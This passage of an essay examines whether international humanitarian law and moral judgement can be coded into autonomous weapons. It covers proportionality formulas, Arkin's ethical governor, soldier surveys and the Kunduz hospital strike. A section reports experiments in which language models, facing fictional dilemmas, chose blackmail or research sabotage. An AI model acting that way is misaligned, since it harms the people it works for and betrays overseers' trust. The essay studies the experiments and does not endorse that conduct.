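The officers agree about the hospital, the formula and the arithmetic, but disagree about how much the trucks matter. The treaty provides no scale for measuring this. It also doesn't set a value for p, and Kwik and colleagues don't propose one. Arkin's necessity table had the same gap, which his group filled with made-up values.

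States would have to agree on the scoring scales as well as on p. If one army scores advantage out of 10 and another out of 100, the same trucks may score 10 in the first and 100 in the second. The same attack would then have a ratio of 0.4 in the first army and 0.04 in the second. Two states could both load p = 0.5 and still apply limits that differ tenfold.

They would also have to agree on which gains to count. The ICRC describes an attacker launching autonomous weapons against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. Destroying one radar may be worth little by itself but a great deal as part of that attack, and lawyers have long argued over how much of the larger gain an attacker may count.

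The minimisation formula also fixes in advance a judgement that the law leaves to the commander. Suppose a bomb gives an advantage of 10 and a harm of 4, while a small missile gives 7 and 3. The ratios of harm to advantage are 0.40 and 0.43, so the formula picks the bomb, which has the lower ratio but does more harm. Kwik and colleagues used a ratio because commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. But the commander is supposed to decide whether three points of advantage are too much to give up to avoid one point of harm, and the formula always gives the same answer.

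Kwik and colleagues call their aim exploratory and make no claim about whether anyone could build the whole system, but they show that the legal tests are simple once someone supplies the numbers.

### Learned estimates and written tests

In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) describe where the numbers might come from. They split the software into a part that estimates them and a part that applies the law.

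The estimating part lists the available options and removes any aimed at an unlawful target. For each remaining option, it predicts the possible results and their probabilities, and scores each result for military advantage and civilian well-being. Some of its modules could be machine-learning systems whose workings are hard to explain. The legal part consists of explicit tests. An option must comply with weapons treaties, meet the commander's goals and pass the tests for choice of target, proportionality and minimisation. The software then ranks the remaining options by military advantage. If none remain, it has found no lawful attack that meets the commander's goals.

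The split lets people see why an attack passed or failed. If the weapon bombs a hospital, an investigator can check whether it ran the proportionality test and what numbers it used, but may not be able to find out why the harm score was 4. Zurek and colleagues think this is tolerable because human commanders can't explain such judgments in detail either. They imagine the enemy's high command meeting in a hotel with civilians inside, or in a museum full of art. Reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to attack, and none could say exactly how much weight they gave to each extra officer killed or waiter injured.

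The scores for each option are averages over its possible results:

expected score = Σ (probability of each result × score of that result)

Suppose a strike has a 90% chance of a harm of 1 and a 10% chance of a harm of 31, perhaps because a fuel tank may explode. The expected harm is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 31 = 4, the same as for a strike certain to cause a harm of 4. But the model counts only results more likely than a threshold t. Setting t at 10% removes the explosion from the sum and lowers the expected harm to 0.9. With an advantage of 6, the ratio of harm to advantage falls from 0.67 to 0.15, and the attack becomes lawful. So t can matter as much as p, although it looks like a technical setting.

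Zurek and colleagues say that scoring the results is the main technical and moral difficulty. Programmers could write a scoring formula by hand, or people could score many possible results and train a program to imitate them. Zurek and colleagues argue that human judgement still influences the weapon indirectly in either case. The ICRC rejects the idea that numbers can capture such assessments and insists that people must judge the particular attack. Both sides think the judgement has to come from people, but they disagree about whether scores that people gave to other cases, perhaps years earlier, can count as a judgement of the current attack.

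States could share the written tests fairly easily. To share the estimates too, they would have to agree on the training data and who labels it.

### A formula that runs backwards

The 2023 model also shows how easily a coded rule can depart from the law. It scores civilian well-being, Civ, which is inversely proportional to harm, so a higher score is better. The article prints the proportionality test as

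MA ≤ p × Civ.

If p = 2 and the well-being score is 5, the right-hand side is 10. An attack with an advantage of 8 would pass, but one with an advantage of 12 would fail, even though it would leave civilians just as well off. This reverses the law, under which a greater advantage makes the same harm easier to justify.

The 2022 formula shows what the test should have been. If, for simplicity, harm equals 1 / Civ, then IH / MA ≤ p becomes

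MA × Civ ≥ 1 / p.

With this version, a greater advantage can only help an attack pass. The printed formula may be an editing slip, because the article's text describes the proportionality rule correctly and its minimisation test does use the product MA × Civ. The article also refers to equations 8, 9 and 10, although its numbering stops at 7. But Vestner quotes a rule from a related 2022 paper by Zurek and others that has the same fault if read literally, because it treats harm as excessive when the score for civilian life and property is *lower* than the military advantage.

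Lawyers who reviewed only the text would have approved the rule. But a weapon that ran the printed formula could have refused to attack an important target and attacked a minor one, even if both attacks would do the same harm to civilians. A simple test would catch this error by giving the software two attacks that differ only in their military advantage and checking that it never rejects the more valuable one while approving the other.

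The formulas for choosing between targets have smaller faults. In the 2022 version, "else select y" also applies when the two advantages are *not* similar, so the formula selects y however much harm attacking it would cause. The 2023 version compares only targets with exactly equal advantages, whereas the treaty's rule covers "similar" ones. If attacking one target gives an advantage of 10 and causes heavy harm, and attacking another gives 9.9 and causes none, both targets pass, and only the minimisation test can distinguish between them.

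Tests that are reasonable on their own can also give wrong results when combined. In the 2023 model, the minimisation test compares each option with all the others, including those that fail a different test. Suppose a small strike has the best balance of harm and advantage but doesn't meet the commander's goals. It fails the goals test, and every other option fails the minimisation test by comparison with it. The drone then doesn't attack, even if one of the other options was lawful. This error at least spares civilians, but an army that discovered it during a war would be tempted to switch off the test.

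### Numbers that armies already use

Armies already estimate civilian harm in numbers, though mostly for a person to read. The US method is called collateral damage estimation, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued an instruction on it in 2012. According to Vestner, the method has five levels, draws on past data and modelling, and can estimate how many civilians a strike may kill or injure. The commander then decides whether the expected harm is acceptable. In 2015, the European Union's diplomatic service issued its own document on limiting collateral damage in EU-led operations.

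Software produces parts of these estimates. One set of US algorithms simulates a weapon's effects many times. Another program, DCiDE, estimates how many noncombatants are in an area and predicts things like the area's demographics from the types of vehicles there.

These tools estimate IH, the top of the fraction. Other programs rate the military significance of enemy threats, which is a first step toward estimating MA. But the US military's law of war manual says that deciding whether harm is excessive doesn't necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis, because it often means comparing unlike things. The US military therefore has a detailed official method for estimating the harm but leaves p to the commander.

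A casualty cut-off limits how many civilians an attack may be expected to kill. Schuller's hypothetical example, "do not kill more than five civilians", is easy to code if the weapon can recognise civilians, but it is a poor substitute for proportionality because it ignores the military advantage. Schuller says most military leaders would agree that nobody may bomb an orphanage to kill one foot soldier on the roof. A limit of five would allow that attack if four children were inside, but it would forbid a strike on the enemy's entire high command if six civilians were nearby. A limit of zero would protect civilians best, but Schuller thinks any army that adopted it would lose.

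A cut-off could still be useful in a shared rule set as a ceiling on civilian losses, applied in addition to the proportionality test. An ICRC commentary has suggested that the law already contains such a ceiling, making very extensive civilian losses unlawful whatever the military advantage. Vestner reports heavy criticism of this reading, including the objection that the treaty's word is "excessive", not "extensive". States that wanted a ceiling would probably have to agree on it as a new rule and choose the number themselves.

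### Advice for lawyers, or a verdict from the machine?

In *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict*, Ashley Deeks (2020) proposes using code to advise the people who apply the law. Lawyers and programmers would identify the relevant rules and the facts that matter to each rule, then train an algorithm on past cases. After the algorithm made a prediction, military lawyers would decide whether the legal test was met and advise the commander.

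Deeks summarised the proposal in the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), using the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a person is dangerous enough to detain. It might use data on hostile acts, past detentions, links to armed groups, tribal relationships and communications. The designers could set it to show only high-confidence predictions. Deeks compares this with bail algorithms, which predict how dangerous a defendant is but leave the decision to the judge. Tax software goes further and reliably works out what a person owes, but it relies on tax law's many rates and thresholds, and the law of targeting has hardly any.

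An autonomous weapon can't consult a lawyer once deployed, so it can't follow the last part of Deeks's proposal. The earlier work would still help states that wanted a shared rule set. Deeks expects that writing such algorithms would push officials within a government to agree, before a crisis, on which law applies and which facts matter. It might also make soldiers spell out how they reach decisions without a computer.

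Vestner thinks the effects will go further and change the law itself. To program a weapon, a state has to replace words such as "doubt" and "excessive" with numbers. A required level of statistical certainty then replaces the standard of the reasonable commander. Vestner thinks these numbers are more likely to spread to human decisions than to remain a sort of "special computer law" for machines, because it is simpler for an army to use the same definitions everywhere and because commanders who work with the software will come to think in its terms. Allies would compare their settings, and some might become common standards. The meaning of the treaties would become more mechanical without any change to their wording.

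Collateral damage estimation supports part of this prediction, since people already use a number routinely when they make these decisions. It is weaker evidence that the numbers will become law. A value of p hidden in one army's software can hardly shape customary law, because other states can't follow or object to a number they can't see. A shared rule set would make the number public. Vestner also notes that states might refuse to agree on one because vague law leaves them more room to decide for themselves.

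## Can moral judgement be written down as rules?

A decent soldier might not make an attack that the law allows. George Orwell described such a case in *Looking Back on the Spanish War*. He was out sniping when an enemy soldier jumped from a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he held back partly because the trousers made the man look like a fellow creature.

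The law of war would have let Orwell shoot the soldier who was holding up his trousers. The soldier hadn't surrendered and wasn't wounded, so he wasn't hors de combat. Arkin's ethical governor would also have allowed the attack if the orders covered enemy soldiers and no stored prohibition applied. A programmer could add a prohibition on shooting people who are holding up their trousers, but it wouldn't protect a man who is shaving or carrying a pot of stew, and it would protect a machine-gunner whose trouser belt has snapped.

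MacIntosh (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* that knowing what law is includes knowing that you should sometimes break it. A machine that applied every rule perfectly would still lack that knowledge.

### The anti-codifiability argument

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that no machine could ever supply what is missing. Most objections to autonomous weapons concern faults that engineers might fix, such as poor target recognition, and they wanted one that would hold however good the technology became. John Danaher sets out their reasoning on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. In slightly rearranged form, it runs:

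1. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules.
2. Machines can only follow such lists.
3. Therefore machines cannot make moral judgements.

In just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how people may fight, those who kill should be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. On this view, if machines can't do that, nobody should delegate killing to them.

Purves and colleagues focus mainly on the first premise. They quote John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, cases would "inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that good moral judgement doesn't work from general principles at all, because it responds to the particulars of each case. Other philosophers give principles a larger role but think that people need judgement to apply them.

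The premise is plausible as a claim about the whole of morality. Danaher agrees but isn't certain, and he doubts that anyone could prove it well enough to settle which weapons armies may use. A weapon also doesn't need to apply the whole of morality. MacIntosh points out that people divide moral work between them: police officers don't write the laws they enforce, and privates don't decide whether to go to war. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes a similar reply by Burri (2018), in which a conscientious commander sends the weapon only where it can recognise conditions that are sufficient to make killing permissible. Schuller's unmanned submarine, which hunts other submarines at depth, will never meet a man holding up his trousers, but a drone hunting infantry might.

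MacIntosh also argues for rules on the grounds that people who enforce the law get tired, take sides and want revenge, whereas programmers can take their time and have colleagues and outsiders check their work for bias. MacIntosh admits that this works best if law is a set of unambiguous rules that officials apply literally. If law is a continuing argument about what the rules mean, a machine can take over only the most clear-cut parts, such as parking enforcement. The law of targeting contains both unambiguous rules and rules whose meaning is disputed.

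Logic sets a different kind of limit. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, constructed a variant of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram. One of the robot's two options is clearly better, but no program can work out which. It would have to solve the halting problem, predicting whether any given computer program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. The case is contrived, and a person in the robot's place would presumably be stuck too. It means no one can promise that a machine will behave perfectly morally, but a drone that can't work out the better option can usually decline to fire.

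### Do machines only follow lists?

The second premise is less plausible now than when Purves and colleagues treated it as fairly obvious. Danaher objected at the time that a programmer can have a machine infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, compare morality with the board game Go. Nobody can write explicit instructions for playing Go like an expert, yet machines became experts. Language models have since weakened the premise further. Given Orwell's story, a current model can discuss why the trousers mattered, although no programmer wrote a rule about them.

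A neural network still runs on step-by-step instructions, as a defender of the argument could point out, but these instructions are for multiplying and adding numbers, and none of them is a moral principle. The premise is true of the instructions that make a computer run, but the argument needs it to be true of moral rules as well. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, concludes that the restrictions of their coding prevent autonomous weapons from being full ethical agents. This conclusion is more convincing for a governor with a fixed list of prohibitions than for a system that learned from millions of examples.

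But the rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can play itself millions of times and find out which moves worked. There is no comparable way to score the decision to spare the man with the trousers, so a program can only learn what certain people thought about cases like his, and they may have been wrong or disagreed.

The first premise is also a bigger problem for a shared rule set than the second, because a rule set is a list. If good judgement can't be written down as a list, machine learning may still get some of it into a weapon, but it will be spread across the millions of numbers inside a trained network. States would then have to share the network or the examples used to train it.

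### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues' second argument against autonomous weapons is that even if one always made the choices a good soldier would, it wouldn't act for the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who follows every rule but isn't moved by moral reasons. Some such people get into armies because recruiters can't always spot them. A government that deliberately filled its army with them would be doing something worse than admitting a few by mistake, and Purves and colleagues think that deploying autonomous weapons on a large scale would be similar.

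The usual reply is to judge weapons by what they do. Danaher distinguishes three kinds of mistake. A soldier can get the facts wrong, for example by missing that a figure is a child, carry out a good decision badly, perhaps by firing too late, or make the wrong moral judgement. A machine might be worse at moral judgement but make fewer mistakes of the other two kinds. In Danaher's invented example, a soldier with sound morals selects a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time, and a machine with no morals does so 5% of the time. Over 200 attacks, that would be 40 wrongful attacks by the soldier and 10 by the machine. It would be hard to justify the 30 additional wrongful attacks to their victims by citing the soldier's motives.

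Purves and colleagues accept much of this. They consider their objection a serious reason not to use the weapons, but say a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it. They even grant that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would, in that respect, be morally better than one that can't.

Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, challenges them on the comparison with soldiers. Real soldiers often act for the right reasons, but some kill out of hatred. A machine can't act for the wrong reasons because it doesn't act for reasons at all, and Young thinks this makes it preferable to ordinary troops. On motives alone, only ideal troops would be better than machines, and even then the lives that machines might save could make them the better choice.

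It is also disputed whether machines must always lack moral reasons. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that an entity with no felt experience could still act intentionally, possess moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons. If so, a lack of consciousness alone wouldn't support either of Purves and colleagues' arguments. Semler's claim is about what is conceivable, and doesn't depend on any existing AI system having these capacities.

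The outcome-based reply seems right wherever somebody has measured the outcomes. But motives also help people predict what someone will do in an untested situation. Orwell's comrades could guess that a man who spared the runner would be reluctant to shoot a prisoner. When a drone has passed 200 test attacks, people have much less basis for predicting what it will do in a 201st that is unlike the rest, and the error rate from the tests won't reveal this.

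The argument from reasons applies to every machine, whatever software it runs, so no improvement to the shared rules could answer it. A state that finds the argument decisive should therefore want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

### Trained habits

Don Howard, who proposed the common legal reviews discussed earlier, also wants to supplement Arkin's written constraints with trained moral habits. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* draws on virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that puts character before rules. Designers would train neural networks on moral cases until the networks responded well by habit, much as parents bring up children.

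Arkin objects that such learning produces a black box. The robot couldn't reconstruct the steps behind a choice or justify it, and its operator couldn't reliably predict what it would do. He thinks a moral machine should at least provide a justification. He has long preferred formal logic, and told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases".

Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that they make up reasons afterwards when pressed to justify their actions. He questions why we should demand more of robots. Researchers are already working on ways to extract rules and explanations from trained networks.

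This is a fair point about individuals, but it's weaker for an army. Ten thousand drones with the same trained network might all make the same mistake at once, whereas ten thousand soldiers with different upbringings would not. Investigators would then need to know what caused the mistake so that engineers could correct it, and a plausible story made up afterwards could mislead them.

The two approaches can be combined in a way that limits the damage. Formosa and Ryan classify Arkin's own design as a hybrid because it includes an "ethical adaptor" that can tighten the constraints after seeing the results of an action, but cannot loosen them. A trained network could have the same one-way power. It could block attacks that the written rules permitted, but could not approve attacks that they forbade. The man with the trousers might then survive even though no one had written a rule for his case.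 If the network wrongly blocked an attack, the army would lose a lawful target. No one could predict which targets would be lost this way, and generals may object to that.

### Teaching a model the reasons

Recent experiments on language models bear on whether it is better to teach a machine what to do or why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic, in fictional dilemmas where an unethical act, such as blackmail or sabotaging research, would serve the model's goal. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical act 22% of the time.

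The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, which helped surprisingly little, lowering the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. A different set, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader check of behaviour. Training on near-copies of the test improved test scores but barely changed results on the broader check.

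In another experiment, the researchers used stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

These results give Howard some support. They suggest that if states gave a learning system a bare list of rules and examples of obedience, it might learn the examples but not the purpose of the rules. A shared rule set should probably include the reason for each rule. For example, a 500-metre limit around hospitals would come with an explanation of what a blast does to a ward and the people who depend on it. But a failure rate of 19%, the improved rate for blackmail, would still be appalling in a weapon. Kutasov and colleagues also say that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. Their experiments put principles into a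 model through training, so they provide little evidence about a model that reads new rules of engagement (ROE) on the day of a mission.

Training on near-copies of the test also carried over poorly to new situations in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such near-copies, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. A weapon might likewise follow a rule about hospitals in settings like those where it learned the rule, but break it in an unfamiliar city at night. This is a good reason to have a separate check outside the model, such as Arkin's governor. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test weapons, and choosing targets may cause failures that office dilemmas don't.

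### Can an army write its own conscience?

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that Arkin's governor fails for a reason unrelated to how well morality can be coded. He finds the comparison with a steam engine misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, since nobody gains from a burst boiler, but an army wants to win, and a governor that works properly will sometimes stop it from making an attack that would help.

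Matthias expanded on this in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*. The point of morality, he said, is to let people decide impartially, and impartial rules will sometimes favour the enemy. A military that writes its own rules has every reason to interpret them in its own favour. The officials who write the ROE and the programmers who turn them into code both work in secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the machine follows even the rules it supposedly contains. Critics in *Communications of the ACM* similarly object that Arkin assumes benevolent users who won't corrupt the weapon's moral performance.

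Matthias takes his example from the rules of engagement for Kosovo that Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another makes enemy aircraft legitimate targets when they are flying over enemy territory. Matthias reads the second rule as covering an airliner, which the first rule protects. Arkin's governor could handle this contradiction, because a single prohibition blocks an attack whatever the other rules permit. But the drone would still have to recognise the airliner, and Arkin's software, not the officers who wrote the orders, would determine which rule took priority.

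As a remedy, he proposes that independent outsiders write the moral software under democratic control, and that the public be able to read it. He even asks whether the enemy should be able to inspect the code, since the enemy has an obvious interest in being treated morally. A shared rule set would partly achieve this, because rival states would write the rules together and none could quietly tilt them in its own favour. But the code that applies the rules might remain secret, as might the settings that determine how certain a drone's target identification must be.

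Matthias's other complaint, that the governor leaves out conscience and dissent, is harder to meet. He considers both central to morality. Some Germans saved lives by refusing orders under the Third Reich, and during the Arab Spring some soldiers wouldn't fire on their fellow citizens. Robots would have obeyed those orders. A common prohibition that no single government could lift would stop robots from carrying out some orders of this kind, but only those that its drafters had foreseen. Rules taken from international humanitarian law (IHL) also concern armed conflict, so a government that sent drones against protesters could claim that there was no war and switch the rules off.

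The interviewers asked Matthias whether moral robots might be possible if all his conditions were met. He said that they might be, but that none of the conditions is met in the real world.

### Minimum, common code or moral code

A common legal minimum can withstand the anti-codifiability argument because it doesn't try to reproduce moral judgement. Armies already give the same written law to soldiers with very different consciences. The argument applies only where the law calls for judgement, as it does with "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm. Such a minimum would not protect the man with the trousers, so any mercy would have to come from the commander who decides where to send the drone, or from stricter national orders.

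A full common code would also include rules of engagement (ROE), which are already written orders. But officers write ROE for readers with common sense, and could rely on a pilot who read the two Kosovo rules not to conclude that airliners were legitimate targets. The people writing a common code could not rely on drones to have that common sense, and any contradiction they missed would be in the drones of every army that had adopted the code.

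McDowell's objection applies fully to moral rules that go beyond the law. States could still agree on particular acts of restraint, such as not attacking a lone soldier who is unarmed and running away. A programmer could write each of these as a constraint, and some would save lives, at least until the enemy exploited them by sending messengers unarmed. If states also wanted the judgement behind such rules, they would have to agree on thousands of examples and train a common network on them. Their lawyers could not read the trained network as they could the examples.

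## Could machines obey the rules as well as soldiers do?

A weapon with incomplete rules and no conscience might still kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaces, and Ronald Arkin's case for the ethical governor depends on that possibility. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he writes that he doesn't expect robots to be perfectly ethical in battle but is convinced they can do better than people. Don Howard's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* uses the average human soldier as its standard.

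One of Arkin's reasons is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, even at the risk of being shot. It also feels no fear or anger, and it needn't suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to make new information fit what they already believe. Arkin thinks this tendency contributed to an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also expects robots to have better sensors, such as radar that sees through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster than a person could. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, though an unarmed robot could do this too.

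Arkin's claims about how well machines could obey the rules are mostly predictions. He lists distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the unsolved problems, so his argument relies heavily on evidence of how badly soldiers behave.

### What American troops admitted in Iraq

In 2006 an Army team studying the mental health of American troops in Iraq asked about their ethics for the first time. Commanders wanted to improve training, according to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. Between late August and early October, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines filled in anonymous questionnaires. Arkin reprints the main findings, including these:

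| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging property | 43% | 30% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they didn't know what to do | 28% | 31% |

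About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property when it wasn't necessary, and 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Those who were angry or had lost a member of their team reported more misconduct.

Accounts of the survey disagree about how many soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Time gives 55%, which fits Arkin's 45% who did not agree that they would. But a table in Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, gives 44%. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, makes the finding sound worse by stating that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines "would not report" such an act. Someone who chose a neutral answer also didn't agree, and might well have reported a killing.

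The sample wasn't typical of the Army. Officials chose the units with the most exposure to combat, as Jelinek (2007) noted in *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*. The units' own mental health staff handed out the questionnaires and posted them back, according to Cooper, Newton and Yarvis in *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07*. Although the survey was anonymous, some troops may have hidden what they had done, and no investigator checked the answers.

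A more serious problem for Arkin's comparison is that the survey didn't count attacks, so we can't work out how often a soldier who fired at a supposed fighter hit a civilian instead, which is the figure to compare with a drone's. Much of the misconduct, such as kicking people, is also impossible for a drone carrying missiles. Arkin's figures from Vietnam have a similar weakness, because they combine men who had seen atrocities with men who had helped to murder noncombatants. In the 1975 study he cites, the combined group included all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat.

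Some of his evidence even supports the opposite conclusion. In one Army study from the Second World War, only 15% of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have since disputed that figure, but if many soldiers really are reluctant to kill, replacing them with machines would remove that restraint as well as the anger.

The standard set by the average soldier can also change. In late 2007 and early 2008, one American division in Iraq tried a new kind of ethics training. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, officers showed their subordinates clips from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, then led a discussion of what the soldiers on screen should have done. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade, surveyed before the training, with 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share who reported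 needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

The surveys had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers who had just completed the training knew which answers their officers wanted. The fighting may also have changed between the surveys, which matters because the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct better than anything else. Still, if an hour and a half of film clips had even half that effect, a robot that could follow the rules better than the soldiers of 2006 might not do better than the same brigade two years later.

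### Why people break rules they accept

Lack of knowledge explains only some violations. *The roots of behaviour in war*, by Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, reports on research for the ICRC that included questionnaires for about a hundred current or former fighters in each of Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo. It also draws on an earlier survey of some 15,000 civilians and fighters in 15 war zones. Almost everywhere, people accepted the general principles of international humanitarian law (IHL), but they disagreed about specific cases, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who help the enemy.

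In their account, fighters who break the law go along with their group, leave responsibility to their superiors and come to see themselves as victims with a right to strike back. They are rarely sadists. Fighters who have suffered violence become more likely to commit it, at least in the short term.

Unlike a soldier, a governor has no urge to impress comrades or avenge a brother. It also can't accept a rule and then fail to apply it, because an active constraint blocks the attack whenever its conditions are true. But Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard found that violations come less often from criminal orders than from the absence of clear orders to respect the law, or from a hint that violations will be tolerated, and a machine depends on its orders at least as much as a soldier does. If no rule covers a particular atrocity and the attack passes the other checks, the weapon will carry it out.

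*Behind the scenes* (Terry and McQuinn, 2018) summarises a later ICRC study of what restrains fighters in two state armies and six armed groups. Researchers gave Australian and Philippine soldiers hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether to protect their own unit or civilians. The law had much more influence when the soldiers' peers supported it. Restraint also lasted longer when soldiers saw a crime as "not who we are" than when they saw it only as illegal.

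A stored constraint needs no such support and doesn't weaken after a bad week, but people still choose its settings. In the 2006 survey, 11% of soldiers said that members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement (ROE) to accomplish the mission. A unit that did this could also lower the drone's certainty threshold or raise the military value it assigned to targets, and the drone would apply those settings every time.

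### The hospital at Kunduz

Anger explains very little about one of the best-documented failures of recent years, the American attack on a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. Early on 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on the hospital, which was run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). The crew meant to hit a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. The US military's inquiry counted at least 30 dead. MSF puts the number at 42, including 14 of its own staff.

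The crew had taken off more than an hour early, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list, the military's record of places its forces must not attack. MSF had given the hospital's coordinates to American officials, and the hospital was on the list. According to PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*, somebody emailed the data to the aircraft during the flight, but it didn't arrive and the sender didn't check that it had.

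Afghan forces supplied the correct coordinates for the Taliban building. But the crew thought someone had fired a missile at them and stayed more than eight miles away, which made their targeting system less accurate. It directed them to an open field, according to the inquiry's account, quoted by Texas Public Radio (2016). They then searched for a building that matched a description from the ground. *Answers to MSF's Questions in Response to the U.S. Military Investigation* (2020) reports that the American ground commander remembered it as "a long T-shaped building" with a small offshoot. The hospital was close to the field and roughly fitted the description.

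The crew had two more chances to notice the mistake, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report on Afghan hospital attack ‘shocking,’ medical group says* (2015). When the gunship flew closer, its targeting system pointed to the correct building, but the crew disregarded it. A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's exact coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram Airfield, where nobody realised the location was on the no-strike list.

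The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. MSF began alerting American officials at about 2:19, and the firing stopped at about 2:38, according to the *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* by CENTCOM, the US military command responsible for the region.

CENTCOM (2016) blamed human errors, compounded by equipment and procedural failures, and named fatigue as a contributing factor. The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict and their rules of engagement. The military did not call the strike a war crime, because it reserves that label for intentional acts and found that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. MSF called it gross negligence and asked for an independent investigation, which was reasonable because the US military had investigated itself.

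Kunduz supports two of Arkin's reasons rather well. The crew kept believing in their first identification when their own equipment contradicted it, much as he says people do under stress. They had also kept their distance to protect themselves, which left them too far away for the equipment to work properly. An army willing to lose an unmanned aircraft might have let it fly closer.

### Would a stored location have saved it?

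Howard claims that a drone built to Arkin's design and given the same task "simply would not have fired at the hospital." The drone's rules would have listed the hospital's coordinates as a no-fire area, and the drone could also have recognised a red cross or red crescent on the roof.

The second safeguard would probably have failed. The inquiry found that the hospital had no internationally recognised emblem that the crew could readily see at night. A drone with similar sensors would have had the same trouble.

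The coordinates are a much stronger argument. Just before firing, the crew knew exactly where they were aiming, and the military knew exactly where the hospital was. A simple program comparing the two locations could have raised the alarm in a fraction of a second. Arkin's governor lets people override a prohibition, but the crew would first have had to read that the target was a hospital, which they did not know.

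However, the comparison assumes that the drone has a list on board. A drone launched in a hurry might also leave without one, and an update sent by email might never reach it. Howard's claim holds only if the drone cannot attack until it has loaded a current list. Commanders whose troops were under fire would find that restriction hard to accept.

The drone would also need to locate its target accurately. At long range, the gunship's system pointed to a field more than 300 yards (about 275 metres) from the correct building. A drone with the same error could aim at the hospital but record its target as being 275 metres away, outside a no-strike circle with a radius of 100 metres. The crew's later coordinates were accurate, so a last-minute check would have caught the mistake, but a check made only when the crew first spotted the building might not have.

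After the strike, the military started loading the no-strike list into its crewed aircraft before take-off. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) also recommended clear instructions for using the list and a back-up plan in case command systems failed during an operation. None of these measures required an autonomous weapon, so the best evidence for storing protected places in a weapon is also evidence for giving the same information to a human crew.

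### What machines have done so far

Automated weapons have also killed the wrong people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar, and the crew accepted this and fired. On the Vincennes, the deaths followed the opposite mistake. Members of the crew believed the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's equipment correctly recorded that it was climbing.

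These weapons tracked aircraft by radar. Recognising people and buildings is harder, and armies publish little about how well their software does it. The simulated drone that Diller and colleagues tested was good at telling military targets from civilians but often marked targets that had bystanders nearby.

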